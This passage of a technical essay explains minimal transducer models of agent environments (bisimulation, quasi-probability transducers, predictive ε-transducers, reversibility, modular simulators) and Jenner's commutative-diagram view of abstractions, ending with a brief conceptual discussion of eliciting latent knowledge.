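where the sum runs over all sequences of memory states. A partially observed MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of states, is a special case. Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface has at least one transducer, namely the one that remembers the entire history. They compare it to Funes, a character of Jorge Luis Borges who cannot forget anything.

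A homomorphism between transducers consists of a map for memory states, a map for outcomes and a map for actions, under which the probabilities add up as they do in an MDP homomorphism. For a simulator, the last two maps must leave everything unchanged, because the agent under test keeps its own sensors and controls. The condition on the state map φ is then

κ′(y, z′ | a, φ(s)) = Σ κ(y, s′ | a, s), with the sum over all s′ for which φ(s′) = z′,

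where κ′ belongs to the smaller transducer. The starting probabilities must add up in the same way. This is the commuting condition with the outcome included. Since the action map cannot vary from state to state, it does not allow the corridor to be folded in half.

### Merging memory states

Rosas and colleagues prove that these reductions are exactly the bisimulations of the transducer, and that merging bisimilar states never changes the interface. Two states in the same group must give the same probability to every combination of outcome and next group. The paper's definition is too weak because it compares outcomes and next groups separately, although its proof uses the combined condition. Suppose one state emits 0 and moves to group A, or emits 1 and moves to group B, each with probability one half. A second state emits 0 and moves to B, or emits 1 and moves to A, with the same probabilities.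 Both states give equal probabilities to each outcome and to each next group, but if A then emits only 0s and B only 1s, an agent can tell the two states apart.

In the paper's main illustration, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. If six cards are red and seven black, merging all orders with the same sequence of colours reduces these to 1,716 states without changing the robot's experience.

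To check whether a smaller transducer exists, one can calculate the probability of a history's outcomes, given its actions, from each of the n memory states. This gives a vector of n numbers for each history. The canonical dimension is the largest number of these vectors that are linearly independent. If it equals n and the machine can reach all its states, no transducer with fewer states can produce the same interface.

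The five-cell corridor passes this test. Each cell can produce a sequence of readings that no other cell can:

| Starting cell | Actions | Readings before, between and after the actions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | left | end, end |
| −1 | left | middle, end |
| 0 | left, left | middle, middle, end |
| 1 | right | middle, end |
| 2 | right | end, end |

The five vectors are therefore independent, and five states is the minimum.

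### Smaller models with negative probabilities

If the canonical dimension is less than n, some state is redundant, but merging states may not remove the redundancy. For example, suppose a cabinet contains two lamps. The agent can set each lamp on or off, then open one of two doors. Opening a door shows the agent one lamp and switches both off. The cabinet has four states, and no two are bisimilar. An ordinary transducer needs all four, because each setting determines what the agent would see behind each door, and this pair of answers is different for every setting.

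But the agent can never look at both lamps before they reset, so the canonical dimension is only three. For every possible test,

(on, on) = (on, off) + (off, on) − (off, off).

If the agent opens the first door, the right side correctly gives a probability of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 that the lamp is on. The second door works in the same way. So three states are enough if the model can represent "both on" by the weights 1, 1 and −1. These weights are called quasi-probabilities because they add up to 1 like probabilities, but one of them is negative. A transducer that allows such weights is called a generalised transducer.

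Rosas and colleagues use earlier proofs to show that a linear transformation can always shrink a generalised transducer when its dimension is lower than its number of states. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds this transformation. They know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary transducer.

The model is more efficient but harder to interpret, a trade-off central to the paper. Because a state cannot be sampled with probability −1, one cannot simulate a sequence of hidden states and inspect what happened. Outcomes are still easy to simulate, since the model gives a valid probability for each next outcome.

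The gain in efficiency is also less clear than it looks from the number of states. An ordinary simulator of the cabinet needs only two bits to store which of four states it is in, while the generalised one has to store three real numbers.

### The canonical model of what an agent can know

A simulator can keep information the agent cannot know, such as the agent's starting cell. Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its memory contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. One way to build such a model is to replace each memory state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over memory states, and update the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and outcome.

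Another way starts from the interface alone and groups two histories if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. These groups are the memory states of the ε-transducer. Merging bisimilar states provably reduces every predictive model of an interface to the ε-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model. It keeps exactly the part of the past that helps any agent predict.

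The smallest predictive model can be larger than the smallest simulator. Suppose the agent starts in a random cell of the corridor and senses only whether it is at an end. Its possible beliefs are:

- any of the five cells (1 belief)
- one of three neighbouring cells at either end of the corridor (2 beliefs)
- one of two neighbouring cells (4 beliefs)
- −2 or 1, and −1 or 2 (2 beliefs)
- one known cell (5 beliefs)

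That makes 14 states, compared with five for the simulator. An agent that starts in cell 0 or 1 and alternates between left and right never finds out which cell it started in.

For the deck of cards, Rosas and colleagues propose tracking only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² states. This works only until the robot has gone through the deck once. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so a robot that remembers the order can predict them all. With six red cards, the full predictive model has 3,431 states. The robot knows the whole colour sequence in 1,716 of them and part of it in the other 1,715.

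Some finite simulators have ε-transducers with infinitely many states. Related work suggests that neural networks can handle such cases with compact representations that are not ordinary probabilities. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from three random processes. Two of these processes need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary model but only a few dimensions in a generalised one.

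For each process, a fixed linear map with an added constant turned the network's internal activity into the beliefs of the compact model. Such a map recovered these beliefs more accurately than those of an ordinary model that remembered only the last three symbols. The fit was poor for untrained networks, so the structure came from training. A researcher who looks only for ordinary probabilities inside a network might therefore miss what it has learned. But the networks only predicted sequences and took no actions, so the experiment does not test a world model that an agent could use.

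### Running a model backwards

After an agent causes damage in a simulator, a developer may want to know which earlier events made the damage likely. Rosas and colleagues ask when a transducer can run in reverse, going from each memory state to the one before it while still producing the same interface.

Their smallest example, the delay channel, shows why this can fail. Each outcome repeats the agent's previous action, so the machine only has to remember one action. With two possible actions, it has two memory states:

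κ(y, s′ | a, s) = 1 if y = s and s′ = a, and 0 otherwise.

If the memory starts at 0 and the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0. The two memory states produce different outcomes, so the machine has no smaller equivalent. An agent that knows the first memory state also knows every later one, so the ε-transducer has the same two states.

If we read the record from the end, the reversed machine receives the actions 1, 0, 0, 1 and must emit 0, 0, 1, 0. Each of its first three outputs is the action it will receive one step later. If the agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, no machine can reliably predict them.

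By the theorem, an environment can be reversed if and only if the previous memory state, given the present one and the action that led to it, does not depend on any other actions. The delay channel fails this condition because its previous memory state is itself an earlier action. The corridor fails because it has walls. An agent that has just gone right and is now in cell 2 was previously in either cell 1 or cell 2, and its earlier actions help determine which. A ring of cells meets the condition because the present cell and the last move determine the previous cell. Shuffling makes the deck of cards irreversible, but the deck would be reversible if the robot could instead move the bottom card to the top.

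One can still reason backwards about a transducer that cannot run in reverse. Rosas and colleagues derive a matrix that gives the joint probability of the first and last memory states, given everything the agent did and saw. Summing over the first state gives the belief about the last, and summing over the last gives the belief about the first. In the corridor, if the agent reads "middle", goes left, reads "middle", goes left again and reads "end", it must have started in cell 0.

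### Splitting a simulator into modules

Rosas and colleagues prove these results for exact models, leave approximate versions to future work, and report no experiments. Their reductions of a transducer also need the whole transducer as input, which may already be too large to write down.

The same researchers, with two others, propose a different way to save memory. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, split one large transducer into several small ones that pass outputs to each other. In one of their examples, a model of a solar-powered Mars rover has three modules:

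- navigation, which turns motor commands into camera images
- weather, which changes by itself and determines the sunlight
- power, which combines the motors' use of energy with the sunlight to give the battery voltage

Splitting a simulator into modules can help even when it must not drop anything. If the corridor has twenty lamps and the agent can see them all, the simulator has to track each one. A single machine would have over five million states, while one module for the cell and one for each lamp would have 5 + 20 × 2 = 45 states in total.

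To find such modules, Boyd and colleagues introduce intransducibility, the amount of information that the past gives about a module's future outputs and memory when its present memory and future inputs are known. If a group of variables forms a module with the given inputs, this amount is zero. The algorithm finds the smallest group that passes the test, separates it and repeats the search on the rest.

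The search could require a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added variable. The result may also depend on which of several equally small groups the algorithm picks first. The theory covers only networks without feedback. An agent that reacts to what it sees creates feedback, so extending the theory to networks with feedback matters for testing agents.

### How much an abstraction should keep

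A simulator must keep everything the agent might observe, but an agent that builds a model for its own use can drop more. In *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner discusses what such a model should keep. Jenner treats an ontology as an encoder and proposes that a good one satisfies the commuting condition, at least approximately. Jenner presented this as an early idea, and later wrote in *ejenner's shortform* that purely conceptual work without collaborators had probably not been a good use of time.

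Jenner's example is a robot that has to catch a ball. If it tracks only whether it has caught the ball, it can recognise success but cannot predict it. Tracking the ball's position and velocity in the camera image improves its predictions, and tracking them in three dimensions makes the predictions nearly perfect, ignoring the effects of air. The robot could also predict perfectly by tracking nothing, but it would never know whether it had succeeded. The objective therefore sets the minimum the model must keep, and the commuting condition determines what else the model needs to predict that minimum.

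The same test works for operations other than the passage of time, and the information a good abstraction keeps depends on which operations it has to support. Jenner argues that if computers only ever added numbers, the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point would be almost as reasonable a summary of a number as its leading digits. Adding two such blocks of digits usually gives most of the correct block of the sum. This fails for multiplication because digits from all over both numbers affect the middle of the product.

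#### Wentworth's stricter condition

Jenner compares this with the work of John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who studies abstractions as the information that remains relevant far away. In Jenner's reading, which Wentworth might not fully share, the abstract state must predict the next state of the world itself, not just the next abstract state. For a deterministic environment, this means that some function G satisfies

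T(s, a) = G(φ(s), a) for every state s and action a.

Applying φ to both sides gives φ(T(s, a)) = φ(G(φ(s), a)). The commuting condition then holds with F(z, a) = φ(G(z, a)), so Wentworth's condition implies Jenner's.

The reverse is not true, because the five-cell model of the corridor cannot predict the lamp. But the two conditions nearly agree for predictions many steps ahead. If the lamp is on now, the probability that it will be on after n steps is ½ + ½ · 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.9 after one step and 0.506 after twenty. Knowing the lamp's current state hardly helps predict its state twenty steps later, so the five-cell model predicts the full state at that point almost as well as the ten-state model does.

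The stricter condition rules out the empty model without requiring an objective, so one can look for the smallest abstraction that satisfies the condition. Jenner's condition allows smaller models for an agent with a specified objective, because predicting the rest of the world would not improve the agent's plans.

#### Is there a single smallest abstraction?

Two ontologies can each keep something that the other drops, so neither has to be the smaller one. This raises the question whether there is always a unique smallest ontology that satisfies the commuting condition and represents the objective. Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), which applies the idea to computations such as neural networks, listed this question as open, and Jenner later added that the answer is yes.

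For finite MDPs, the splitting algorithm already finds such a model, with the reward as the objective. Several approximate models can be equally small and equally accurate, because near-equality is not transitive.

A unique smallest abstraction can also be uninformative. In *Research agenda*, Jenner describes an encoder that takes any intermediate stage of a computation, runs the rest of it and outputs the final answer. The answer is the same at every stage, so the abstract state never changes and the commuting condition holds perfectly. In the corridor, an encoder could work out which end the agent will reach under a fixed policy. Its abstract state would stay the same for the whole walk and contain no information about how the agent gets there. Jenner suggests that an abstraction may have to meet a further requirement to reflect how a computation works.

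A commenter on the agenda objected that real abstractions nearly always leak, meaning that details they leave out still affect the result, and argued that a theory of abstraction should therefore be mainly about leaks. Jenner agreed that useful abstractions of neural networks will be inexact, but expected that many problems already arise in the exact case and that their solutions would carry over to the inexact one.

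#### Translating an AI's model into human terms

Part of Jenner's motivation was a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK: how to get an AI system to report what it knows about the world, even when humans cannot check. In this framework, the AI and the human each have an encoder, and the task is to find a map from the AI's abstract states to the human's. Jenner considers three ways to define this map with diagrams:

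- The translation of the AI's state must match what the human would have believed anyway. This reproduces the human's mistakes, so the AI's better knowledge is lost.
- Translating the AI's prediction must give the same result as translating its present state and letting the human predict. This makes the two models agree with each other, but not necessarily with the world. If the human believes that lamps never switch, a translation that always reports "on" passes the test whatever the real lamp does.
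- The translation must help the human make good predictions about the actual world. Jenner considers this essentially the same as an earlier proposal called imitative generalization.

The commuting condition tests whether predictions are consistent, but several translations can pass it, and only some report what the AI knows. Jenner doubts that a simple extension of the diagrams would identify the right one, and suspects that some important structure is missing.
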